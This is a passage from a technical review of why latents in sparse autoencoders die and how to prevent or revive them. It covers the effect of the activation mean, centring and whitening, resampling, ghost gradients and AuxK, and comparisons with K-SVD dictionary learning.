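| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 20 | 42% | 99% |

The TopK column includes the latents that never get above zero. With TopK, only about 480 of the 8,192 latents ever fire at $\gamma=5$, and about 110 at $\gamma=20$. As $\gamma$ grows further, the share of dead latents approaches 50% for ReLU, because half of all random vectors point away from the mean. For TopK it approaches 99.2%, where the same 64 latents fire on every input.

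The 3% estimate for $\gamma=1$ is too low because the approximation ignores that the varying part raises the threshold. On a typical input, the pre-activations have a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}$ across latents. At $\gamma=1$ the threshold is therefore $2.42\sqrt2\,s$, or about $3.42\,s$, and a latent is dead if its constant part is below $-0.84\,s$, as it is for about 20% of latents. At $\gamma=5$ the same correction adds less than one percentage point. Simon and colleagues also regard the TopK formula as accurate only when $\gamma$ is above 3.

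### Tests on real activations

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic activations with a constant offset in one of 50 dimensions. Initial death rates rose steadily with $\gamma$, and the ReLU rates were close to the predicted curve. They then measured $\gamma$ and initial death rates for 454 combinations of model and layer across language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. The formulas have no adjustable parameters, so this is good evidence that $\gamma$ matters.

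A rank correlation is weak evidence that the predicted rates are accurate, and some are too high. In the middle layers of ESM3, death by ReLU was 5 to 15% less common than the formula predicts, because activations there take extreme values more often than they would under a normal distribution. In one layer, the largest varying part among 100,000 inputs was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution, so some latents fired that should have been dead according to the formula.

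The correlations also depend on how one measures $\gamma$. Activation vectors can differ greatly in length, especially in vision models, and the long ones inflate $\sigma$ more than $\mu$, so Simon and colleagues normalise each vector before computing $\gamma$. This completely changes the result for the vision model DINOv3-7B, where without normalisation the layers with higher $\gamma$ had *fewer* dead latents (a correlation of −0.61). Normalising seems justified because, when the biases are zero, multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't change which latents fire.

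### Why training is slow to revive them

The shared bias $b_d$ can learn the mean, which removes the constant part. Simon and colleagues tracked this on synthetic data for up to 2 million training steps. At $\gamma=20$, latents that were sometimes above zero but never in the top $k$ began to fire within about 200,000 steps. The live latents had grown to reproduce the mean and then shrunk, which lowered the activation needed to enter the top $k$. Latents that were always below zero took far longer, and none of them revived when Simon and colleagues froze $b_d$.

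The formula gives how far $b_d$ has to move. Once $b_d$ has covered a fraction $\beta$ of the distance to $\mu$, the constant part is only $(1-\beta)\langle w_i,\mu\rangle$. A latent that has been dead from the start still has its original random encoder vector, so the formula still applies to it, with $(1-\beta)\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$. In the experiment with $\gamma=20$, $b_d$ had covered about 90% of the distance after 2 million steps. That is equivalent to $\gamma=2$, at which the formula puts fewer than 2% of latents below zero. For $\gamma$ of 30 or more, $b_d$ had covered only 50 to 70% of the distance. With $\gamma=30$ and 60% covered, the formula still puts 36% of latents below zero, compared with 44% at the start.

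The bias $b_d$ learns slowly because the live latents learn to reproduce the mean first, which leaves little error to move $b_d$. The latents learn it faster because the gradient of an encoder vector contains the input as a factor, so it grows with the size of the mean, while the gradient of a bias does not. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights and trained $b_d$ alone at $\gamma=20$, it covered 99% of the distance to the mean in about 120,000 steps. In normal training, it had covered only 87% after a million steps.

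Meanwhile, other latents die: as the live latents shrink, some fall below zero on every input. At $\gamma=20$ these new deaths offset about half of the TopK revivals, and at $\gamma=30$ nearly all of them. AuxK, an auxiliary loss for dead latents, prevented most of the new deaths at moderate $\gamma$ but did not speed up the learning of $b_d$.

Two layers with the same $\gamma$ can also recover at different speeds, because the time $b_d$ needs depends on the absolute size of the mean. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead, but the mean of the AlphaFold3 activations is about 160 times as long as that of the ESM3 activations. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for ESM3.

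### Removing the mean

If the mean is the cause, starting $b_d$ at the centre of the data should prevent these deaths. When Simon and colleagues tried this, the share of dead latents at the start fell from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On a middle layer of ESM3 with a $\gamma$ of about 8, the difference lasted through training. By the end, about 75% of latents were dead without centring, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centring. Centring made little difference on models with low $\gamma$, such as GPT-2.

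The extra latents on ESM3 were useful. Simon and colleagues took 187 biological concepts from a protein database and counted those that at least one latent detected with an F1 score above 0.7, which requires few false alarms and few misses.

| Latents | Concepts without centring | Concepts with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred autoencoder found more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. For AlphaFold3, the evidence covers only death rates because concepts were not counted.

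Fewer dead latents do not always mean a better dictionary. Normalising each ESM3 activation vector instead of centring the data cut the death rate to about 20%, yet the autoencoder found fewer concepts than the one trained without preprocessing, which had far more dead latents. Centring can also seem to prevent dead latents when the autoencoder is not sparse enough. Simon and colleagues tested it with JumpReLU, an activation function that sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. On AlphaFold3, no latents were dead, but more than 640 were active per input instead of the target of 64.

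Many of the dead latents are dead before the first gradient step, so gradient descent cannot have killed them by reaching a local minimum. The starting point isn't stationary either, because $b_d$ and the live latents still have gradients. The loss is flat in the parameters of the dead latents, and $b_d$, the one shared parameter that could revive those with pre-activations below zero, moves too slowly. Starting $b_d$ at a different value solves the problem without changing the objective or the optimiser.

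### When the variance lies in a few directions

Centring failed on the genomic model Evo1. It reduced the share of dead latents at the start of training from 96% to only 73%, and 58% were still dead after training. Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but four directions account for 99% of their variance.

To see why this kills latents, suppose all the variance lies along a single direction $v$. After centring, each input is a multiple $a$ of $v$, and the pre-activation of latent $i$ is $a\langle w_i,v\rangle$. The 64 latents with the largest $\langle w_i,v\rangle$ rank highest whenever $a$ is positive, and the 64 with the smallest rank highest whenever $a$ is negative. At most 128 of the 8,192 latents can therefore ever fire, even though none has a constant offset. Four directions allow more varied rankings, but many latents still never rank high enough to fire.

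Simon and colleagues confirmed this by gradually evening out the variances of the Evo1 activations. The number of dead latents fell steadily and reached zero well before the variances were equal. The problem was milder in the first layers of ESM3 and three other models, where 20 to 26% of latents were dead after centring.

Simon and colleagues recommend checking the effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry substantial variance. They define it as $\exp(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the share of the variance along the $j$-th principal component. It equals $n$ if all $n$ directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. They say centring is not enough when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. Judging by their own data, this threshold is only a rough guide. The first layers of ESM3 and of the vision model DINOv2-L have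 effective ranks of 1.4% and 1.3%, but after centring 21% of latents were dead in ESM3 and only 2% in DINOv2-L.

### Death during training

A latent can also start alive and die later. The L1 penalty was an early suspected cause, and the gradient shows how it can kill a latent. When latent $i$ fires, the loss changes with its output at the rate $g_i=\lambda-2\langle d_i,r\rangle$. If the inner product of its atom with the residual is less than $\lambda/2$, this rate is positive, and gradient descent lowers the output. For a random atom in $n$ dimensions, this inner product has a magnitude of only about $\|r\|/\sqrt n$ and is negative half the time. Most updates therefore make the latent less likely to fire until its atom points in a useful direction, and if it stops firing before then, it stops learning.

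Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) used this idea to explain an odd finding. In the widest autoencoders that Bricken and colleagues trained, most latents fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Nanda's replication showed that the encoder vectors of these latents all pointed in nearly the same direction, while their decoder vectors looked random.

Anthropic suggested that these latents had never learned a useful atom. Each time one fired, the gradient reduced its output, until its encoder weights on most of the model's neurons were close to zero. The exceptions were a few neurons that are weakly active on all inputs. After the autoencoder subtracts $b_d$, these neurons contribute a nearly constant value, so weights of the opposite sign act as an extra negative bias. All the failed latents acquired the same weights, which explains their common direction. Anthropic offers this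 account informally, but it fits the random decoder vectors, since an atom that rarely fires stays close to where it started.

Later experiments confirm that the L1 penalty alone can kill latents. Simon and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on centred activations from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. No latents were dead at the start, but about 80% died during training with the strongest penalty they tried.

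The evidence on learning rates is less clear. Simon and colleagues trained on synthetic data with a hundredfold range of learning rates. With centred data, under 6% of latents were dead at every rate. Without centring, over 84% were dead at every rate except the highest. The centred results contradict the paper's claim that a high learning rate can by itself raise the share of dead latents from almost zero to over 90%, with or without preprocessing. High learning rates may well kill latents, but this experiment mainly shows that the choice of rate matters less when the data are centred.

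Adam, the usual optimiser for autoencoders, can also contribute to latent death, according to *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025). Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step. While a latent is silent, both averages decay towards zero. When it fires again after a long silence, the first step under the usual settings is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about three, times the learning rate, which may be enough to silence the latent again. A variant, SparseAdam, does not update the averages or the parameters when the gradient is zero, so the latent takes more normal steps when it returns.

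### Choosing a better start

Most remedies applied at initialization change the encoder vectors, the biases or the data. The simplest is to set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, so that $w_i$ and $d_i$ start out pointing the same way, and then let training change them separately. Gao and colleagues found that this substantially reduced reconstruction error and, together with AuxK, accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents.

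The first updates of a TopK autoencoder help explain the benefit. The reconstruction is still poor, so the residual $r$ is close to $y-b_d$ and $g_i$ is roughly $-2\langle d_i,y-b_d\rangle$. If $w_i=d_i$, the latent fires only when this inner product is positive, and gradient descent then strengthens its response. If $w_i$ and $d_i$ are independent random vectors, the inner product is negative about half the time the latent fires, and in those cases the update weakens the latent. But copying the decoder doesn't remove the effect of the mean, since a latent whose shared direction points away from $\mu$ still starts below zero.

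The arithmetic mean isn't always the right centre, because outliers can shift it. Gao and colleagues set $b_d$ to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to a sample of the data. (The mean minimises the total *squared* distance.) In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If 99 values are 1 and one value is 1,000, the mean is about 11 and the median is 1.

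For 15 of the 19 models that Simon and colleagues tested, centring the data on the mean or the geometric median made no difference. In the other four, a few tokens had such large activations that they pulled the mean far from the typical input. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of latents were dead at the start without centring, 89% with the mean and none with the geometric median. Bricken and colleagues had already started the decoder bias $b_d$ at the centre of the data, but later papers differ on whether that centre was the mean or the geometric median.

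Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) instead leaves $b_d$ at zero and uses a sample of the data to set each latent's own bias $b_i$ so that the latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs. With a million latents, each one starts out active on 1% of inputs. This choice of $b_i$ compensates for any constant offset $\langle w_i,\mu\rangle$. Anthropic considers this step important for avoiding dead latents but did not test each part of its recipe separately. Training starts out very dense, with about 10,000 latents active per input, and the sparsity penalty rises from zero over the whole of training to reduce that number.

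Wang and colleagues propose Active Subspace Initialization for data whose variance is unevenly spread. They found that the outputs of attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, have an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for most other activations. (They compute the shares $p_j$ from singular values instead of variances, which gives higher effective ranks than the definition above.) Autoencoders trained on attention outputs also had far more dead latents.

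The method finds the $q$ directions in which the centred data vary most, collects them as the columns of a matrix $V$, and projects every random starting atom onto them:

$$W_d\leftarrow VV^\top W_d,\qquad W_e=W_d^\top.$$

No atom then starts out pointing mainly in a direction where the data hardly vary. On attention outputs of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 dimensions, $q=768$ and 32,768 latents, the projection reduced the number of dead latents from about 16,100 to 4, while AuxK left about 55. The reconstruction error, as a share of the variance, was 0.334 for the plain autoencoder, 0.322 with AuxK and 0.317 with the projection. Projecting onto random directions instead made the results worse, so the choice of directions matters.

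With a million latents, the projection alone left many latents dead, more than AuxK did, but reconstruction was still better. With SparseAdam added, under 1% of latents were dead, compared with 87% in the plain autoencoder. This suggests that both the starting point and the optimiser matter at the largest sizes.

The projection depends on sparsity from the start of training. When Wang and colleagues began with many active latents and gradually reduced the number, it helped little or not at all, because the atoms drifted away from the chosen directions early in training. The projection therefore combines poorly with Anthropic's dense start. It also made little difference on activations with nearly full effective rank. On Evo1, Simon and colleagues got few dead latents only when they set $q$ to 1 or 2, which starts thousands of atoms on a line or in a plane.

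Wang and colleagues say they have not established why low effective rank goes with dead latents, and their data contain an exception. The main activation stream of Llama-3.1-8B has almost the same effective rank at layers 15 and 23 (3,611 and 3,634 of 4,096), but with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active, 46% were dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23. The mean might explain some of this difference, but they do not report $\gamma$. The mean could also explain part of the method's success. Wang and colleagues start both biases at zero, so if the mean lies largely outside the chosen directions, the projection removes most of the constant part as well.

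### Whitening the data

PCA whitening changes the data instead of the autoencoder. It subtracts the mean, rotates the data onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so every direction has the same variance. On all the models Simon and colleagues tested, including Evo1, this left no dead latents at the start of training.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, argue that whitening also improves the search. They generated two-dimensional data from two sparse sources and evaluated about a million candidate dictionaries, one for every pair of 1,024 angles. Without whitening, there were several local optima, and the dictionary with the sparsest codes was not the true one, so a better search would not have helped. After whitening, the landscape was smoother and the dictionary with the sparsest codes was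 close to the true one.

The example is unusually favourable to whitening because it has only as many atoms as dimensions. If the sources are uncorrelated, whitening then makes the true atoms orthogonal, leaving only a rotation to find. When there are more atoms than dimensions, as in practice, they cannot all be orthogonal, so whitening simplifies the problem less.

Whitening had mixed effects when Sarawatula and Klindt trained ReLU and TopK autoencoders on activations from the language models Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The accuracy with which a single latent could identify a known concept rose from about 76% to 81% for both types. Scores on two tests of whether switching off a few latents removes a concept improved clearly for ReLU autoencoders (from 0.18 to 0.27 and from 0.02 to 0.10) but not significantly for TopK. The share of variance that the autoencoders explained fell by about four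 percentage points for both types.

It isn't clear why whitening helps. Simon and colleagues attribute the gains to a loss that counts errors in minor directions as heavily as errors in major ones. But Sarawatula and Klindt reverse the whitening before they compute the error, so the weighting of errors doesn't change. Their version does change the input to the encoder, the L1 penalty and the scale of the gradients. They also didn't report death rates, so we can't tell from their results whether the improvement came from having fewer dead latents.

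### Classical starting dictionaries

K-SVD and its relatives usually start from random unit vectors or randomly chosen training signals. They have no ReLU and select atoms by the absolute value of the inner product. An atom that points away from the mean is as useful as one that points towards it, because its coefficient can be negative. The latent deaths that are slowest to reverse in an autoencoder therefore have no counterpart in classical dictionary learning.

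But selecting by absolute value does not prevent the other kind of death. Suppose thresholding, the coding step of ITKrM, picks 64 of 8,192 random atoms for each uncentred data point. The cutoff is now 2.66 standard deviations in either direction, and the same reasoning as for the TopK formula gives 93% unused atoms at $\gamma=5$ and 99% at $\gamma=20$, almost the same as for a TopK autoencoder.

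The classical loop should recover much faster, though. In K-SVD, the update turns each selected atom towards the direction that best fits the remaining error of the signals that use it. At high $\gamma$, the first atom updated therefore moves close to the direction of the mean. From the next pass on, matching pursuit can remove most of the mean with this one atom, so its other choices depend on how the signals differ. K-SVD also has no slowly learned bias to wait for and no encoder that still contains the old random directions.

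If the starting atoms are normalized training signals, matching pursuit uses every atom at least once, provided no two of the chosen signals are parallel. The atom $y/\|y\|$ has an inner product of $\|y\|$ with its own signal $y$, the largest possible for a unit vector, so matching pursuit picks it first for that signal. But such an atom is a mixture of true atoms. If the signal contains 20 nearly orthogonal true atoms in equal amounts, the starting atom has an inner product of only about 0.22 with each. The convergence results of Ruetz and Schnass require each starting atom to correspond to a particular true atom, and this one does not. If the data are also uncentred, with $\gamma=5$, two random signals have a typical cosine similarity of $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$, or 0.96, so the starting dictionary is full of near-duplicates.

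Sarawatula and Klindt point out that whitening has been standard in classical sparse coding since the 1990s. Autoencoder researchers, however, have often trained on raw activations. Comparing K-SVD with an autoencoder on the same model can therefore be misleading if only one of them receives centred or whitened data, because preprocessing alone can determine whether most of the dictionary is used.

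## Reviving dead latents: resampling and auxiliary losses

Centring the data prevents many latents from starting out dead, but the first remedies in language-model autoencoders mostly acted during training. Researchers either overwrote the weights of dead latents or added a loss term that gives inactive latents a gradient.

### Neuron resampling

Bricken and colleagues overwrote dead latents four times, at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a run of 1 million steps. They call the procedure neuron resampling:

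1. Mark as dead every latent that has not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activation vectors.
2. Compute the loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale this input to unit length and use it as the latent's new atom.
5. Point the encoder vector in the same direction, with 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors, and set the latent's own bias to zero.
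6. Reset the Adam optimiser's running averages for all the changed weights.

The long window in the first step protects latents that represent rare features from being resampled. A latent that fires on one input in 10 million fires about ten times in 102 million inputs, so it counts as alive. But the window also protects useless latents, such as the group in the widest autoencoders that fired extremely rarely, in one case on only about one input in 10 million. Bricken and colleagues consider these latents dead in practice.

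Drawing inputs with probability proportional to their squared loss directs new latents toward the inputs the autoencoder handles worst, since an input with three times the loss is nine times as likely to be drawn. Drawing at random also makes the new latents more varied than always taking the worst inputs, which may resemble one another and so could give many latents nearly the same atom.

The factor of 0.2 limits the disturbance to the rest of the autoencoder. Suppose the live encoder vectors have unit length and $b_d$ is zero. On its own input $y$, the new latent then adds $0.2\,y$ to the reconstruction, which changes the squared error by

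$$-0.4\,\langle r,y\rangle+0.04\,\|y\|^2,$$

where $r$ is the residual. This is an improvement if $\langle r,y\rangle$ is more than a tenth of $\|y\|^2$. With a full-length encoder vector, it would have to be more than half. If the reconstruction falls 30% short in the direction of $y$, for example, the weak latent lowers the error by $0.08\,\|y\|^2$, while a full-strength one would raise it by $0.4\,\|y\|^2$. Setting the bias to zero matters too, because a strongly negative bias left over from before could keep the new latent silent.

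Bricken and colleagues don't explain why they reset Adam. With the usual settings, 12,500 steps without firing shrink a latent's average squared gradient to about four millionths of its old value and its average gradient to almost zero, so the reset has little to erase. A full reset also restarts the correction that Adam applies in its first steps, which reduces a revived latent's first step from about three times the learning rate to the learning rate itself.

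Bricken and colleagues report that resampling produced more latents that were probably interpretable, and a lower loss, than either leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights. They give no figures for this comparison and describe the evidence for their training choices as anecdotal. They also report that the loss jumped after each resampling, and that training diverged if they resampled too often.

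One weakness is that the new atom copies a whole input, including the part that other latents already represent. If the reconstruction accounts for 80% of the input's squared length and the residual is at right angles to it, the new atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the residual. Training then has to remove the redundant part. (K-SVD has a similar step, which replaces an unused atom with a badly represented signal.)

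### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic proposed ghost gradients as a better alternative. These come from an additional loss that trains dead latents to reproduce the residual. A latent counts as dead here if it has not fired for 2 million tokens, a much shorter window than in resampling. With pre-activations $z_i$ and atoms $d_i$, the loss for one input is

$$L_{\text{ghost}}=c\,\|r-s\hat r\|_2^2,\qquad \hat r=\sum_{i\ \text{dead}}\exp(z_i)\,d_i.$$

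The factor $s$ scales the dead latents' output to half the norm of the residual, and $c$ scales the additional loss to match the ordinary reconstruction error. The gradient computation treats $s$ and $c$ as constants, and does the same for $r$ where it is the target.

The exponential replaces the ReLU because it has a positive slope everywhere, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation receives a gradient. Anthropic reasoned that because the output is shorter than the residual, training would tend to lengthen the output by raising the pre-activations until the latents fire.

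This works only if the output points roughly towards the residual. Suppose the residual has length 2, so the scaled output has length 1. If the output points along the residual, the squared error is 1, and a longer output would lower it. If the two are at right angles, the squared error is 5, and a longer output would raise it. A longer output lowers the error only when the angle between them is below 60 degrees. As long as the dead latents' output is unrelated to the residual, the additional loss therefore lowers their pre-activations overall. It also turns their atoms towards the residual, and once the angle is below 60 degrees, it starts to raise the pre-activations.

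Autoencoders trained with ghost gradients had very few dead latents, often none. They performed at least as well as resampled autoencoders with the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the compute needed for training, but Anthropic thought this was often worthwhile, because more than half of the latents in very large autoencoders could be dead even with resampling.

In February 2024, Anthropic reported a bug in its implementation of ghost gradients that had treated every latent as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in first tests on larger ones, and Anthropic said it did not understand well when or why they helped. The bug's effect suggests that an early gradient towards the residual helps even live latents, perhaps by giving their atoms a useful direction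 before the L1 penalty can make the latents inactive.

### Why Anthropic dropped both methods

By March 2024, after fixing other bugs and changing its training procedure, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful gains from several earlier improvements, including ghost gradients. The new procedure, which it published in April, used neither ghost gradients nor resampling. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, where a dead latent is one that had not fired on 10 million samples.

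Two of the changes are directly relevant to latent death. The encoder now started as the transpose of the decoder (a tied start), and the penalty weight $\lambda$ rose from zero over the first 5% of training. The gradual increase gives atoms time to move toward useful directions before the L1 penalty can stop their latents from activating. Anthropic considered a third change the most important overall. It allowed atoms to have any length and multiplied each latent's output by the length of its atom in the L1 penalty.

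The 2023 setup had often given large autoencoders a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical ones. Anthropic did not test all the changes separately, so it isn't clear which made revival unnecessary. Anthropic also left open whether resampling might still help by replacing live latents that contribute little.

### AuxK

Gao and colleagues kept the idea of training dead latents on the residual but simplified it. Their auxiliary loss, AuxK, turns the total loss into

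$$L+\alpha\,\|r-\hat r\|_2^2,\qquad \hat r=\sum_{i\in A}z_i\,d_i,$$

where $A$ contains the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations on the current input. Typical settings are $\alpha=1/32$ and $k_{\text{aux}}=512$, or more generally a power of two near half the number of dimensions. A latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. Gao and colleagues also normalise the auxiliary error for each token, since residuals change in size as training proceeds. They found that results did not depend much on the exact settings.

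AuxK reuses the encoder's pre-activations, so it adds only about 10% to training compute. It updates only the highest-ranking dead latents on each input, so different inputs can train different latents. Ghost gradients instead update all dead latents on every input, pulling them towards the same residual.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures in tests on GPT-2 small with about 2 million latents and $k=32$. With AuxK, tied initialization or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. Their largest autoencoder, trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, had 16 million latents, of which 7% were dead.

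The revived latents also seem to have become properly active. Gao and colleagues did not find the separate group of latents that fire extremely rarely, which Bricken and colleagues had seen. This matters because a latent that fired once every 10 million tokens would count as alive but be nearly useless.

### Dead latents at large sizes

Anthropic's new procedure did not keep the number of dead latents low at every size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used it to train three autoencoders on the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and most latents in the largest were dead. The table compares their results with those of Gao and colleagues. In every row, a latent is dead if it did not fire on 10 million tokens.

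| Autoencoder | Latents | Measures against latent death | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 2 million | none | up to 90% |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | 16 million | tied start, AuxK | 7% |
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | tied start, gradual penalty | 2% |
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | tied start, gradual penalty | 35% |
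| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | tied start, gradual penalty | 65% |

Increasing the dictionary from 4 million to 34 million latents made it eight times as large, but the number of live latents grew only about 4.3 times, from 2.7 million to 11.7 million. Some of the latents counted as dead may represent very rare features. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of that size.

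The table suggests that AuxK helps in very large autoencoders, but the comparison is not controlled, because the language models differ and Templeton and colleagues used ReLU with an L1 penalty, while Gao and colleagues used TopK. In much smaller autoencoders, the choice of remedy mattered less. Gao and colleagues also trained ReLU autoencoders, using four rounds of resampling on GPT-2 and a gradually increasing penalty on GPT-4, and these had about as few dead latents as the TopK autoencoders, or fewer.

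### The latents that AuxK cannot reach

The AuxK formula above gives a gradient even to latents with negative pre-activations, but in practice the code applies a ReLU first. Simon and colleagues point out that a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input then outputs zero in the auxiliary loss too, and receives no gradient. AuxK can therefore train only dead latents whose pre-activations are sometimes positive but never rank in the top $k$.

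Even these latents revived about equally fast with and without AuxK in the synthetic experiment with $\gamma=20$, where the mean is 20 times as large as the variation around it.

AuxK helped mainly by preventing the new deaths that occur as the live latents shrink. It gives latents outside the top $k$ a gradient that helps keep them above zero. At $\gamma=30$ or more, most of the always-negative latents were negative from the start, so AuxK has fewer deaths to prevent.

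This fits the result on the middle layer of ESM3, where AuxK cut the share of dead latents from about 75% to about 25% but no further. At that layer's $\gamma$ of about 8, the formula for death by ReLU predicts that 30% of latents start out below zero on every input. The match is only rough because $b_d$ also moves during training, which revives some of these latents. In the models with the most dead latents, AuxK left at least 75% of all latents dead.

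On synthetic data with $\gamma=40$, AuxK also reduced the number of dead latents to nearly zero, though only after about 800,000 steps. This result is harder to explain because, by the formula, 46% of latents should have started out negative on every input, where AuxK cannot reach them. Simon and colleagues attribute the recovery to a collapse of the top-$k$ threshold, which AuxK speeds up, but a lower threshold does not help a latent that is always below zero. AuxK may affect such latents indirectly, in a way their explanation omits.

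### What a lower loss shows

If resampling lowers the loss, it may have moved training out of a bad solution, or it may only have made unused latents active. Tang and colleagues argue for the first explanation. Their theory links dead latents to partial minima, and they tested resampling as a way to escape those minima.

Tang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for 30,000 steps of 4,096 activation vectors each. One run used ordinary training, and the other resampled dead latents after 5,000 steps. Because the resampled run reached a lower final loss, they conclude that resampling lets the optimiser escape spurious local minima.

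Unused capacity could explain this result equally well. A dead latent contributes nothing, so an autoencoder with half its latents dead is equivalent to one half the size, and larger autoencoders generally reach a lower loss. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 activations, relative to always predicting the mean. For $k=32$, it gives 0.445 with 65,536 latents and 0.419 with 131,072. If half the latents in the larger autoencoder were dead, reviving them should therefore lower the error by about 6%, even if the live latents had already found the best dictionary of their size. If 90% were dead, reviving them all should lower it by about 19%. These figures may not carry over to Llama, but they show that reviving dead latents can lower the error substantially without correcting the live ones.

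The timing also makes it doubtful that resampling helped the autoencoder escape a minimum. After 5,000 steps, the autoencoder had seen only about 20 million activation vectors, a tenth of what Bricken and colleagues used before their first resampling. The live latents were probably still improving, and if so, training had not yet reached any minimum. Even the full run was short, at 123 million vectors compared with 8 billion for Bricken and colleagues. Resampling may have sped up training without changing the solution it would eventually have reached.

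In principle, resampling can do more than fill unused capacity. In the two-feature example from the earlier sections, the live latent has encoder vector $(1,1)$ and atom $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which leaves a squared error of 0.5 on each feature. Suppose resampling gives the dead latent the atom $\phi_1$. The live encoder vector has length $\sqrt2$, and the new one is a fifth as long, so it is $0.28\,\phi_1$.

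In a ReLU autoencoder without a sparsity penalty, both latents now fire on $\phi_1$, and the error on that feature falls from 0.5 to 0.30. The next gradient step strengthens the new latent, weakens the live latent's response to $\phi_1$ and turns its atom towards $\phi_2$. This begins to separate the two features merged in that atom, which gradient descent could not do while the second latent was dead on both.

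Resampling fails under the original example's rule that only the larger latent may fire. On $\phi_1$, the live latent has a value of 1 and the new one only 0.28, so the new latent does not fire and the merger persists. The scaling factor would have to be above 0.71 instead of 0.2. A weak start protects a ReLU autoencoder, but it can make resampling useless when latents must rank in the top $k$ to fire.

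These effects look the same on a loss curve. One test would be to freeze the live latents when the new ones are added. If the loss still fell as far, the improvement would come from unused capacity alone. Another test would be to compare a resampled autoencoder with a smaller one that has the same number of live latents and never had dead ones. Anthropic made a related comparison between ghost gradients and resampling, but it shows only which method makes better use of a given number of live latents.

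### Recipes since 2025

Researchers have not settled on one replacement for resampling. AuxK was still in use in 2026. Simon and colleagues tested it that year, but they recommend centring or whitening the data first.

Anthropic's procedure from January 2025 has no resampling step either. Besides choosing each latent's starting bias so that the latent fires at a set rate, Anthropic adds what it calls a pre-act loss, a small penalty on latents that do not fire. The autoencoder uses JumpReLU, so each latent has a learned threshold $\theta_i$, and the penalty is

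$$\lambda_P\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i-z_i)\,\|d_i\|_2.$$

(Anthropic's published formula has the output $f_i$ in place of $z_i$. Read literally, it would give a silent latent's encoder no gradient, because the output is constant at zero, so the pre-activation is presumably what Anthropic meant.)

This penalty also acts on latents whose pre-activation is always negative. Whenever a latent is inactive on an input, the penalty raises the latent's bias and moves its encoder vector towards that input. The penalty must be very weak, because a useful latent is inactive on almost all inputs. If a latent fires on one input in 100,000, the penalty acts on it about 100,000 times as often as the sparsity penalty does. Anthropic sets $\lambda_P$ to $3\times10^{-6}$ and the weight of the sparsity penalty to 10 to 20.

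Anthropic reported that the pre-act loss was extremely helpful in reducing dead latents but gave no figures. Unlike AuxK and ghost gradients, this loss does not use the residual, so it can make a latent fire without giving its atom a useful direction. The reconstruction error starts to update the atom only once the latent fires.

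## How K-SVD and online dictionary learning replace atoms

Classical dictionary learning has no encoder to reset, so repairing a dictionary only requires choosing which atom to replace and what to replace it with. Simple rules work fairly well for unused atoms, but duplicate atoms need more care.

### The K-SVD update

After the coding step, K-SVD goes through the atoms one by one. Let $x^j$ be row $j$ of the code matrix $X$, which contains the coefficients of atom $d_j$ for all signals. The update has three steps:

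1. Compute the residual without the atom, $E_j=Y-\sum_{i\neq j}d_i\,x^i$.
2. Keep only the columns of $E_j$ for signals that use the atom, and call this smaller matrix $\tilde E_j$.
3. Find the largest singular value $\sigma$ of $\tilde E_j$, with its left and right singular vectors $u$ and $v$. Set the atom to $u$ and its coefficients for these signals to $\sigma v^\top$.

The product $\sigma uv^\top$ is the closest rank-one matrix to $\tilde E_j$, so no other choice of atom and coefficients would leave a smaller error on these signals. Without the second step, the best row of coefficients would usually have no zeros, so every signal would use the atom.

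As an example, suppose five signals use only the merged atom $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Three of them equal $(1,0)$ and two equal $(0,1)$, so

$$\tilde E_j=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

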